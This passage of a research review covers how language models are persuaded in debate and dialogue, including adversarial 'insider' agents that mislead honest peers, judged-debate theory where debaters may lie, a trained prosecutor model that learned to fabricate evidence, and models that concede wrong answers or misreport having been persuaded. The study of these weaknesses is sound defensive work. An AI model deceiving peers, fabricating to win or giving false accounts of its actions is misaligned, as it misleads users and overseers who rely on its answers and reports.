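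These figures are impressive for such a simple equation, but the prediction test may have been easy. Groups usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might have scored well too. Predicting the effect of changes to the network is a better test, and the model correctly predicted the order of the results. Insiders misled honest agents in 65% of cases from the centre of a star network, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% from the edge of a star.

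### When debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, discussion does not draw a group towards the truth, even when the group has no insider.

They model each agent as keeping a tally of votes for every possible answer. Its initial tally represents what it believed before the debate. In each round it answers at random, with probabilities proportional to the tally, then adds one vote for each answer it reads, including its own. Its belief in the right answer, *p*, is that answer's share of the tally. If the agent has *a* votes for the right answer out of *A* in total, and reads *m* answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is *p̄*, its expected belief after the round is

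$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{a + m\bar{p}}{A + m}$$

If *p̄* equals the agent's own belief, *p*, then the right-hand side becomes (*pA* + *pm*)/(*A* + *m*), since *a* = *pA*, and this simplifies to *p*. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale, like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets.

Five identical agents each start with three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is therefore 0.6, and it gives that answer with the same probability, so on average three of the five answers each agent reads are right. Adding these to its votes gives an average tally of six out of ten, which is still 0.6. If all five answers are right, the belief rises to 0.8, but rounds with fewer than three right answers lower it, and on average these changes cancel.

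Voting, by contrast, improves on the individual agents. Choi and colleagues show that if each agent is more likely to choose the right answer than any other single answer, even if that probability is below one half, the chance that a vote selects the right answer approaches certainty as the number of independent voters grows. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 68% of the time, and 25 such agents do so 85% of the time.

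Discussion can reduce this gain. Under the tally rule, if the five agents hold one round of debate before voting, the majority is right 67% of the time instead of 68%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but having read the same answers, they are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof's two main assumptions are that agents update by counting answers, so the reasoning behind an answer has no effect, and that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet the second assumption, but agents arranged in a line or a ring may not. When agents differ, the group's overall belief can still be a martingale if they all read each other and all tallies have the same total.

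Real agents match this only approximately. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B barely changed on most of seven benchmarks, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

Choi and colleagues don't consider adversaries, but their update rule can be used to predict the effect of one. If an insider who always gives the wrong answer replaces one of the five agents, the honest agents read 2.4 right answers on average instead of 3. Their expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.60 to 0.54, 0.50 and then 0.48 over three rounds. A vote without discussion would be right 48% of the time, compared with 68% with five honest agents, because the insider controls one vote. After one round of discussion, the figure falls to 39% because the insider has also influenced the other four agents.

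### Results that escape the theorem

The martingale holds only if right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, so anything that favours right answers breaks it. Choi and colleagues tested the extreme case by letting agents revise wrong answers but not right ones, which amounts to perfect persuasion robustness. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. The experiment needed the answer key, so it indicates how much robustness could improve accuracy but not how to achieve it.

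*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence in place of the answer key. Each agent states how confident it is, and the others weight its answer by that confidence. If agents are on average more confident when they are right, expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. In the five-agent example, if right answers carry a weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, one round raises the expected belief from 0.60 to about 0.65.

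An insider has no reason to report its confidence honestly. If one of the five always gives the wrong answer with a weight of 1, the expected belief of the other four drops to about 0.57. Even honest models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues train theirs to report confidence more accurately. They also propose starting debates from a more varied set of answers, which makes it more likely that at least one model starts with the right answer. Beliefs still follow a martingale once the debate begins.

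An agent's reasons have no effect in either of these models. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives them a role. It assumes that each question has a true concept, a correct way of understanding the task, and that agents are unsure which concept is true. A response is evidence for a concept if it would be more probable under that concept than under the alternatives. Agents combine the evidence by multiplying these probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires.

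This lets one good response outweigh several poor ones. Suppose an agent starts out undecided between a true and a false concept. Two responses favour the false one by 2 to 1 each, and a third favours the true one by 10 to 1. A majority vote would pick the false concept, but multiplying the odds gives 10 to 4 in favour of the true one, a probability of 71%. Hu and colleagues prove that a debate ends more accurately than an initial majority vote if at least one opening response fits the true concept best and the responses are independent once the concept is fixed.

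The theorem also needs the good response to be strong enough to outweigh the others, which its listed assumptions don't require. If the good response favours the truth by only 1.1 to 1 and the two bad ones each favour the false concept by 10 to 1, the same multiplication moves the agent away from the truth.

The independence assumption is also unlikely to hold in a debate, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because agents copy from one another. If four agents repeat one argument that favours a false concept by 2 to 1, a listener who treats the four statements as independent arrives at odds of 16 to 1. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model and concludes that correlated responses can entrench shared misconceptions. An insider that persuades a few other agents benefits from the same error, because the group then counts its argument several times.

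Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the theorems of Choi and Hu are compatible because they describe different situations. Debate is neutral when information flows evenly among similar agents, and corrective when one agent contributes an unusually informative response. They recommend holding a debate only when an agent seems unsure of its answer. Debate can also be harmful when an insider is present, because an agent that persists in a wrong answer makes the flow of information uneven too. In that case, using uncertainty to trigger debate is risky, because the discussion would start just when the unsure agent is easiest to mislead.

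### The premise of judged debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate, in which two debaters argue before a human judge and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Only the judge has to resist persuasion, and the theory concerns what the debaters could gain by lying.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An agent defending a false answer must use at least one false or irrelevant statement to support it, and the opponent can point the judge to that statement. The judge may be able to check it even if they could not have answered the original question. If the claim holds, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither agent could do better by changing only its own.

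A simplified version of the game shows how much this depends on the judge. Let *v* be the probability that the judge sides with an honest debater against a liar, and suppose that two honest debaters, or two liars, each win half the time. Against an honest opponent, honesty wins with probability ½ and lying with probability 1 − *v*. Against a liar, honesty wins with probability *v* and lying with probability ½. Whichever the opponent is, honesty is the better strategy if *v* is above ½, and lying is better if *v* is below ½. In the latter case, training the debaters to win teaches them to lie.

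The judge's sensitivity determines *v*. If the judge picks whichever argument seems more convincing, and the two impressions vary independently, then

$$v = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion, reversing the function *z*. A *d′* of 1 gives the honest debater a 76% chance, a *d′* of 0 makes the debate a coin toss, and a negative *d′* means that lies are more convincing than the truth. Bias, the judge's general reluctance to concede, drops out because the judge has to choose one side or the other.

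Training also changes *v*, because it changes how convincing the debaters are. If they get better at lying faster than at exposing lies, *v* falls. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) develops a formal model of debate because a compelling lie can beat the correct answer in some debates.

Under the 2018 proposal, judges should automatically vote against any debater caught lying, so flawless debaters would never lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) departs from this rule because its debaters were people, who sometimes misread the story they were arguing about and could have lost over an honest mistake.

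*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) replaces the human judge with an ideal one who uses Bayes' rule. For debate to succeed, two debaters who disagree must both be able to justify their answers adequately, and each must be more persuasive when defending the correct answer. This condition is close to the original premise. An ideal judge wouldn't lose accuracy on average by listening, because it would know how often liars produce each kind of message and could discount them accordingly, but real judges don't know this. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists model judges' biases towards long answers, answers in a particular position and agreement, all of which a liar can exploit without making a better case.

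Even when a judge can check any single statement, a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater knows it contains an error but can't find it. Refuting the argument is then harder than making it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites two attempts by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues to limit the computation an honest debater needs. Their doubly-efficient debate (2024) keeps that computation manageable even against an opponent with far more computing power. Their prover-estimator debate (2025) deals with tangled arguments, and under certain stability assumptions the honest debater needs only about as much computation as the dishonest one. Both methods reduce a large question to small ones, which the judge must still answer correctly while a skilled persuader argues over them.

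### What the models leave out

All of these models turn a message into a number (a weight, a vote, a likelihood or a chance of winning), and none explains why an argument works. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a valid proof and an invented citation have the same *w* if they move the target equally far, so the model can't distinguish a target that reasoned well from one that gave in. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights leave out the effects of rhetoric and length. Hu and colleagues come closest to representing an argument's content, but in their model the strength of each response is given in advance rather than derived from its content.

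This limits what the models can predict. A weight estimated from one discussion measures an agent's influence in that discussion, and the same agent may have much more or less influence with a different argument. Zhu and colleagues point out that counting answers also ignores their order, which language models can be sensitive to.

The group models also cover only beliefs or answers, while much of the danger comes from actions. Two code reviewers might both estimate a 0.8 chance that a submission is safe, but whether either should approve it depends on how much damage a flaw would do, which the equations don't include.

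## Experiments with one persuader and one model

The group models take an agent's readiness to concede as given. Researchers measure it most directly by having one persuader challenge one target.

### The standard design

In most of these experiments, the researchers ask the target a question, a persuader argues for a different answer, and the researchers ask the question again. The first answer shows whether the persuader is misleading the target or correcting it.

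Models also change their answers when nobody argues with them. Basta and colleagues asked each of seven models the same set of about 1,860 exam questions four times. Of the questions the researchers could compare, GPT-6 Luna Pro answered 14% inconsistently, and the smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, 33%. A before-and-after comparison would count some of this random variation as persuasion, so the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered the same way all four times. They also added a neutral control, in which the user just asked the model to double-check. If a model changes its answer more often under pressure than in the control, rechecking alone can't explain the difference.

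The target model's reply to the persuader does not reliably show whether its answer has changed, because a model can praise an argument and keep its answer, or reject an argument and then choose the option that the argument supports. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An ignored these replies and repeated the original question outside the dialogue, as Tan and colleagues did.

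Later experiments followed the pattern of two early ones. Xu and colleagues used flat-Earth dialogues to compare bare repetition with appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. Laban and colleagues used no arguments in *Are You Sure?* (2024). Basta and colleagues report that asking "Are you sure?" was enough to make ten models abandon correct answers. Simple doubt still has some effect on newer models, which changed 0% to 21% of their correct answers in the neutral control.

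### What older models did

Tan and colleagues tested whether nine models could be persuaded toward wrong answers and toward right ones, on questions about professional knowledge and about safety. GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine, answered 55.9% of all the knowledge questions correctly before any challenge and 27.3% of them after three misleading messages. It gave up 51% of its initially correct answers, compared with an average of 79% across the nine models.

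The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with the sensitivity and bias that follow from them.

| Model and questions | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 51% | 85% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 12% | 26% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 97% | 99% | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 94% | 72% | −1.0 | −1.1 |

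If we count only the correct answers it lost, GPT-4o did much better on the safety questions than on the knowledge questions. But it also rejected most corrections on safety, and its sensitivity there was about half as high. It was harder to persuade, but no better at distinguishing correct messages from misleading ones. This comparison is rough, because GPT-4o started out wrong on only about 70 safety questions. Llama's sensitivity on safety was negative, which means that misleading messages worked better than corrective ones. The same was true of five of the seven open models.

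Most of the open models abandoned their correct answers about as often when the message only asserted that another answer was correct (76% on average) as when it added supposed evidence (74%). Emotional appeals lowered the rate to 66%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, supposed evidence raised the rate from 32% to 41%. The open models therefore mostly deferred to whoever spoke last, while the OpenAI models responded at least partly to the content of the message.

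Newer versions of the open models gave up correct answers more readily than older ones. On safety questions, the rate rose from 44% for Qwen2-7B to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 46% to 67% between two versions of Mistral 7B. Tan and colleagues again suspect that training on human ratings is the cause. Both newer models also accepted many more corrections, which fits a general shift towards agreement.

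In the live conversations of *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag and colleagues had the target rate its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 as it went. They used 961 debatable claims on politics, ethics and society, and 817 false answers to factual questions. If the rating rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the persuader's score is

$$\frac{s_1 - s_0}{5 - s_0}$$

which is the share of the possible increase that it achieved. Moving a target from 2 to 4 therefore scores two thirds. If the rating falls, they divide by *s*₀ − 1 instead, so that a complete backfire scores −1.

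A model's persuasiveness changed little from one setting to another, but its resistance to persuasion depended heavily on the setting, so a single resistance score would not capture it. On debatable claims, GPT-4o was among the hardest models to persuade with a single argument, yet over four arguments it was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both resisted false answers much better than opinions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku became the most persuadable model in the longer conversations.

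Live conversation also created a problem that scripted messages avoid, because strong targets sometimes changed weaker persuaders' positions. The target then reported agreeing with the persuader, and its rating rose even though it had never accepted the original claim. The rating dropped when the researchers reminded the target of that claim at the end. To check the final ratings, they also had targets choose among written answers, and the two measures matched in over 90% of cases in most settings.

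Huang and colleagues gave six models yes/no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then sent them up to four misleading messages. Their robustness score is the percentage of questions on which a model didn't go from right to wrong. Averaged over the three subjects, it ranged from 72% for GPT-4o-mini to under 4% for Llama 3.2-3B, which made more than four fifths of its switches after the first message. Scores were lowest on medical questions, averaging 18% across models and reaching only 43% even for GPT-4o-mini.

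Surprisingly, Qwen 2.5-7B scored 49%, while a version with ten times as many parameters scored 33%. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that size does not guarantee robustness. But most of the gap comes from hate speech, where the small model scored 61% and the large one 20%, and where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. The larger model did slightly better on general knowledge.

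They also asked models to rate their confidence with each answer, since people who reflect on their attitudes tend to hold on to them. Asking for ratings lowered robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Confidence usually fell before an answer changed, so the ratings may be more useful as a warning sign than as a defence.

Nearly all the models in these three studies, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B families, are at least a generation old. The studies' results are therefore better evidence about how to measure persuadability than about how persuadable current systems are.

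### Right and wrong challenges to newer models

The two October 2026 studies by Basta and colleagues include more recent models and apply the same pressure whether the user is right or wrong. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, three sizes of Ministral 3, and the older Llama 3.3 70B.

For each model, the first study used up to 150 questions the model consistently got right and up to 150 it consistently got wrong. A simulated user pushed for a particular wrong answer in the first set and for the correct answer in the second. The user disagreed plainly, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or cited a textbook. No message gave a reason for the answer, so the suggestion itself was the only new thing for the models to reason about. The study included about 23,000 conversations.

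| Model | Conceded when the user was wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53% to 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% |

The ranges cover the different kinds of pressure. In every model, each kind produced more concessions than the neutral control. When the user was right, all the models except the GPT-6 pair accepted the correction in at least 79% of conversations. In a test that measured only corrections, those models would look admirably open. The GPT-6 models accepted fewer corrections, but their sensitivity was between 1.5 and 1.8, compared with less than 0.9 for DeepSeek and the Ministral models.

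Citing a textbook was particularly effective. Compared with plain disagreement, it made five of the seven models concede more readily, DeepSeek most of all. It also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though the design could have helped them. The textbook was real and well known when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real books had a clue to the correct answer. But the models couldn't look the books up, and the messages didn't say what was in them.

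Forceful wording had little effect by comparison. Four people rated how much pressure each statement put on its recipient, and Basta and colleagues compared the ratings with the concessions in conversations with only one challenge. Stronger statements won more concessions only from the largest Ministral model. For the two GPT-6 models, each extra point of rated strength nearly halved the odds of a concession. Perhaps these models treat insistence without reasons as a sign of a weak case, but the experiment doesn't test this.

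When the user kept challenging the model for several turns, the first challenge was almost always the most effective. Tan and colleagues found the same. Questions reach a third challenge only if the model has already held firm twice, so we should expect a lower concession rate on them even if each challenge is just as strong as the last. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that persistence is harmless.

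After each conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models that had conceded said it had. But Ministral 3 8B denied it after 31% of its concessions to users who had asserted a wrong answer without support. Human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify these explanations, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, operators who rely on a model's own account to detect persuasion will miss some cases.

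The second study, the account-recovery test, examined the model's actions rather than its answers. The simulated customer claimed authority, said that others agreed, cited a source or kept repeating the request.

DeepSeek, Llama, Ministral 3 14B and both GPT-6 models never made an unauthorised change, in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the authorised ones. This group includes Llama, which had given up almost every correct answer in the first study. Ministral 3 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 3 8B falsely reported changing the address in a fifth of the conversations with verified customers.

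Conceding on exam questions is therefore a poor predictor of breaking a clear rule. But the support task was easier in an important way, because the system message settled what the agent should do. An agent that must judge a customer's claim, such as that a parcel arrived damaged, has no such message to rely on. All thirty scenarios also came from one template, so the five perfect records show that these models can hold to an explicit rule but are little evidence of how they handle decisions that call for judgement.

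### Persuaders trained to win

The persuaders in these experiments either followed a script or were general-purpose models with instructions to persuade. A real adversary can do better by practising. The rate at which a target gives up correct answers, *F*, depends on the persuader as well as the target. If *F*(π) is the rate against a persuader π, a test with one fixed persuader π₀ measures only *F*(π₀), and

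$$\max_{\pi} F(\pi) \ge F(\pi_0)$$

A high rate proves that a target is vulnerable, but a low one may only mean that the persuader was weak.

Training lets a persuader practice on a model. Bozdag, Acikgoz, Tur and Hakkani-Tür used a trained persuader in the work that proposed the criterion. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes another, trained against Qwen3-14B. It won acceptance in 52% of conversations with that model, 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than Qwen3-14B. In each case it beat persuaders that had only been given instructions. The experiment counted a success whenever the target accepted what the persuader wanted, which is not necessarily a mistake.

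That persuader kept its advantage against the other two models, which suggests it had learned more than the quirks of its training partner. An attacker could therefore practise on a freely available model before trying to persuade a different one. According to *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), training also improves a persuader with only three billion parameters, so an attacker wouldn't need a frontier model.

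Part of a persuader's advantage comes from choosing a strategy that suits the situation. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that no single strategy works best everywhere and that a persuader trained to choose among strategies does better. A test that averages results over a fixed list of strategies gives equal weight to the ones that fail, which a skilled persuader would drop.

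Training also changes how a persuader argues. Wei and colleagues used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small model played the prosecutor. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a larger model acting as the juror. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much it raised the juror's estimated probability of conviction. The researchers could identify claims with no basis in the list, which is nearly impossible in an open debate.

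A prosecutor based on Qwen3-4B argued before a sceptical juror who began at a probability of 0.1. It raised that probability by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.86 afterwards, while its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern. Both models also fabricated more when they later played a house seller and a nutrition adviser, roles they had not been trained for.

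Nobody had instructed the prosecutor to lie. The tactics that accompanied the largest shifts in the juror's belief included fabrication and distortion, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward didn't depend on whether the tactics were legitimate.

Some of the fabrications may not have been lies. Wei and colleagues took false claims from the prosecutors' speeches and asked the same models whether each one was true. As training went on, the models' fabrications became cruder, yet the models became worse at recognising them, especially when asked mid-trial. A persuader that has lost track of the evidence can mislead a target without intending to deceive, so a test for dishonest intent would miss part of the danger.

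The trial experiment measures influence more directly than harm, because the prosecutor always argued for conviction and the researchers did not check the juror's verdicts against the truth. Still, the juror's final probability averaged about 0.96, which leaves little room for it to have distinguished strong cases from weak ones. The same model served as both the juror and the auditor that counted fabrications, so its blind spots could have affected both results.

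A trained persuader won't always do much better than a script. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to nearly every scripted challenge, which leaves a trained persuader almost no room to do better. Fixed messages understate the risk most for models that appear to resist them, which are the models developers are most likely to trust.

### The effect of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues examined how this affects both the persuader and the model being persuaded. They had seven models try to persuade one another in pairs, and ran three of them with reasoning switched on and off so they could compare each model with itself.

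Targets were harder to mislead when they reasoned. On exam questions the targets had first answered correctly, turning on their reasoning reduced concessions by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its finished argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. Persuaders gained about 21 points by including their reasoning.

The evidence indicates that the persuaders' gain came largely from the amount of text rather than from better arguments. Letting the persuader reason in private gave no consistent benefit. The researchers then replaced its visible reasoning with other text. In this comparison, persuaders succeeded 46% of the time without the reasoning, 66% with it, 62% with meaningless filler of the same length, and 71% when the conclusion was repeated instead. Content still had some influence, because the rate fell to 32% when the reasoning was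 borrowed from another model and could contradict the persuader's conclusion.

In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the most persuasive models, small ones from Mistral and Microsoft, were also among the most easily persuaded. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, resisted best but was only a middling persuader. These results conflict less than they seem to with the idea that persuasiveness and resistance go together, because the study compares different models, which vary in much more than whether they reason. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the same model in two modes is better evidence about reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's resistance is consistent with it.

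It is harder to tell whether reasoning improves a target's judgement or just makes the target stubborn. Zhao and colleagues used their exam questions only to test attempts to overturn correct answers, so those results can't settle this. In Basta and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, which differ in how much they reason, had similar sensitivity. But Luna Pro also runs with hidden instructions from OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. None of these experiments has yet shown that reasoning helps a model accept good corrections as well as reject bad ones.

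### A target that keeps no memory

In most of these tests, the target remembers the whole conversation. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, argues that this makes models look more robust than they are. A model that has refused once may refuse again just because that is consistent with its earlier refusal, which Cai calls refusal inertia. To remove this effect, Cai started a new conversation with the target after every attempt but let the persuader remember what had failed.

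DeepSeek-Chat played both the persuader and the target. The persuader had up to eight attempts to get the target to give a specified false answer to each of 50 simple factual questions, such as what an actress's mother tongue is. It succeeded at least once on 96% of the questions.

That figure sounds worse than the result of a single challenge would. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *q*, then

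$$1 - (1-q)^8 = 0.96$$

gives a *q* of about one third. The true chance surely varied from question to question, but the calculation shows how quickly moderate vulnerability adds up when an attacker can try again. Many real systems do start each session afresh, so an attacker who fails can often return as a stranger. A safety test for such a system should report success over repeated attempts as well as per attempt.

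The experiment doesn't establish refusal inertia, because Cai did not run the same attacks against a target that kept its memory. The persuader that diagnosed each refusal and adjusted its approach did no better than the one that chose its strategies at random and learned nothing from its failures. It succeeded on 45 of 50 questions (90%), compared with 48 (96%), a difference too small to show that simple attacks work better.

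Cai also asked whether the target had accepted the falsehood or was only following instructions. A judge, again DeepSeek-Chat, classified 79% to 85% of the successes as genuine persuasion, meaning that the target presented the false answer as fact. In the rest, the target only complied, for instance by marking the answer as hypothetical. The two can be hard to tell apart. In one success that the judge counted as persuasion, the attacker had redefined the category in the question, so the target may have been answering a different question.

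### Multiple choice, belief and the age of the models

Multiple-choice and yes/no questions are easy to score, but they oversimplify the target's position. A model that has become unsure must still pick an option, so the test records either a complete concession or none. In open conversation, the model could say that the evidence is mixed or ask for a source. Basta and colleagues recorded hedged replies separately, but their scripted user never answered the clarifying questions that models asked in 17% of the conversations in the first study. A vigilant listener should ask such questions, but doing so could not help the models in this test.

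All of these experiments observe a model's answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that it is unresolved whether language models have beliefs, and that a model may agree with someone in conversation but answer differently in a neutral setting. Repeating the question outside the dialogue's record doesn't fully solve this, because the persuader's messages are still in the target's context when it answers. A concession in these tests may therefore end with the conversation and not reflect a lasting change in the model, though it can still do harm if someone acts on the answer straight away.

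GPT-4o gave up 51% of its correct knowledge answers in 2025, and the GPT-6 models gave up at most 25% in 2026. It is hard to judge how much of this difference is progress, because the tests used different questions, messages and rules for selecting questions. Such differences can change the results a lot. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave up its correct answers to about 55% of Huang and colleagues' general-knowledge questions within four misleading messages, and at least 96% of its correct answers in Basta and colleagues' study.

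## Experiments with debating models

In a debate, a model reads several arguments at once, and its peers may be right, mistaken or dishonest. In the simplest experiments, every model tries to answer correctly, so any harm comes from honest mistakes.

### Groups of honest models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the older and weaker Mistral-7B. The agents debated for two rounds, and the researchers compared each group's majority vote before and after the debate. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten groups on commonsense questions, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and school maths problems.

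| Group | Commonsense | Exams | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mistral | 44% → 39% | 34% → 24% | 44% → 46% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58% → 50% | 52% → 44% | 83% → 76% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 75% → 72% | 83% → 81% | 93% → 93% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66% → 64% | 65% → 68% | 88% → 93% |
| One of each | 67% → 65% | 58% → 63% | 87% → 90% |

Across all ten groups and three subjects, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases and rose in nine. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from five runs on 100 questions. But the largest loss was 12 points, while the largest gain was under 6.

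Debating with a weaker model could lower a group's accuracy even when stronger models were in the majority. Two Llamas and a Mistral scored 44% on the exam questions after debating, while a single Llama scored 56% without discussion. The drop was much smaller when a Mistral debated with two GPT-4o-minis.

Debate helped most on maths, where six groups improved, and it never helped on commonsense questions. This may be because an agent can point out a mistake in a calculation, whereas some of the commonsense questions leave little to argue about. For example, one question is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, with options including "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent reconsidering its answer has little to go on except what the other agents chose.

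Results also depended on the make-up of the group. All five gains of three points or more came in groups where weaker models outnumbered the strongest one, so the first vote was poor and the weaker models could learn from the strongest. Even then, no group scored higher than its strongest member did alone. A developer who knew which model was strongest would have done better to ask only that one. The same arrangement could also lower accuracy, as it did on all three subjects for a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals.

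Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. That alone doesn't prove that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because a model that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. A more informative finding is that agents were less likely to abandon a right answer the more other agents shared it.

Wynn and colleagues then told the agents to maximise a payoff that they would earn for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them. A stronger incentive to be right doesn't help an agent that can't tell which of its peers is right, and such an agent might treat their agreement as the best evidence available.

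Larger models can also defer to the wrong peer. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20-Fast discussed photographs of crops. Qwen-VL attributed 882 changes of verdict to GPT-4.1's reasoning and 324 to Grok's. Yet Grok was among the least accurate of the three and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. An agent's explanation for changing its verdict may be unreliable, but how rarely Grok changed its verdict was observed directly. A sincerely mistaken agent can therefore act much like the stubborn insider in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

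### Debate compared with reflection

Neither study can show how much of the change came from reading other agents' messages and how much from simply answering again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using a benchmark they built called MAD Bench, which is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' MADBench. Its 2,400 questions are divided equally among three categories, which are knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. For the rest, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, a change of answer shows influence but not error.

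Three copies of the same model answered each question alone and then debated it for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, each copy went through the same number of rounds but saw only its own previous answer. The researchers ran both conditions with three small open models.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
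| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Changed answers settled before the agent wrote any reasoning, in debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, in reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

Debate therefore improved accuracy slightly over the first vote, though Llama's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. These results are close to what Choi and colleagues' martingale theorem predicts for identical agents. Llama's average combines a rise from 74% to 78% on safety questions with a fall from 76% to 72% on knowledge questions. Debate was clearly more accurate than reflection only for Llama, which became less accurate when it reconsidered alone.

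These figures cover only questions on which the researchers could read every agent's first and last answers. Including the rest would have raised the apparent gain to about three points, because unreadable answers were most common before the debate and would have counted as errors. Some studies that report larger benefits from debate could have mistakenly counted unreadable answers this way.

To find out when agents changed their answers, Batra and colleagues made them choose an answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen went on to change its answer, this early choice already matched its final one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% in reflection. Much of the reasoning Qwen wrote after reading its peers' messages therefore justified a choice it would have made anyway, and a reader of the transcript could easily mistake that reasoning for the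 cause.

A model that chooses early may still have considered the argument, because it processes an argument as it reads it. To test which part of a peer's message influenced Qwen, the researchers showed it either the peer's answer alone or the peer's reasoning without the line stating the final answer. Compared with no message, the answer alone multiplied the odds that Qwen would choose the peer's answer over its own by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. Qwen therefore did more than count votes, although reasoning can reveal an answer without stating it. The test didn't measure whether agents gave more weight to sound reasoning than to unsound reasoning.

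The researchers also labelled a peer's message as the agent's own earlier answer, without changing the message's text. This multiplied the agent's odds of choosing the answer the message supported by between two and nearly four, depending on the model. Moving the message to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

All three models were also influenced more by a peer's stated track record than by its status. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.7 for Qwen and 6.7 for Gemma, whereas calling the peer a professor rather than a member of the public multiplied them by 1.1 and 2.2. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. Relying on track records is sensible, but it helps only if the records are true. An agent that could write its own description would gain more influence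 by inventing a good record than by inventing a title.

### Why agreement after a debate is weak evidence

Suppose three agents each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 0.512, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.008. When all three agree, their answer is therefore 64 times as likely to be right as wrong. If two of the agents copy the third, they always agree, and the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one agent.

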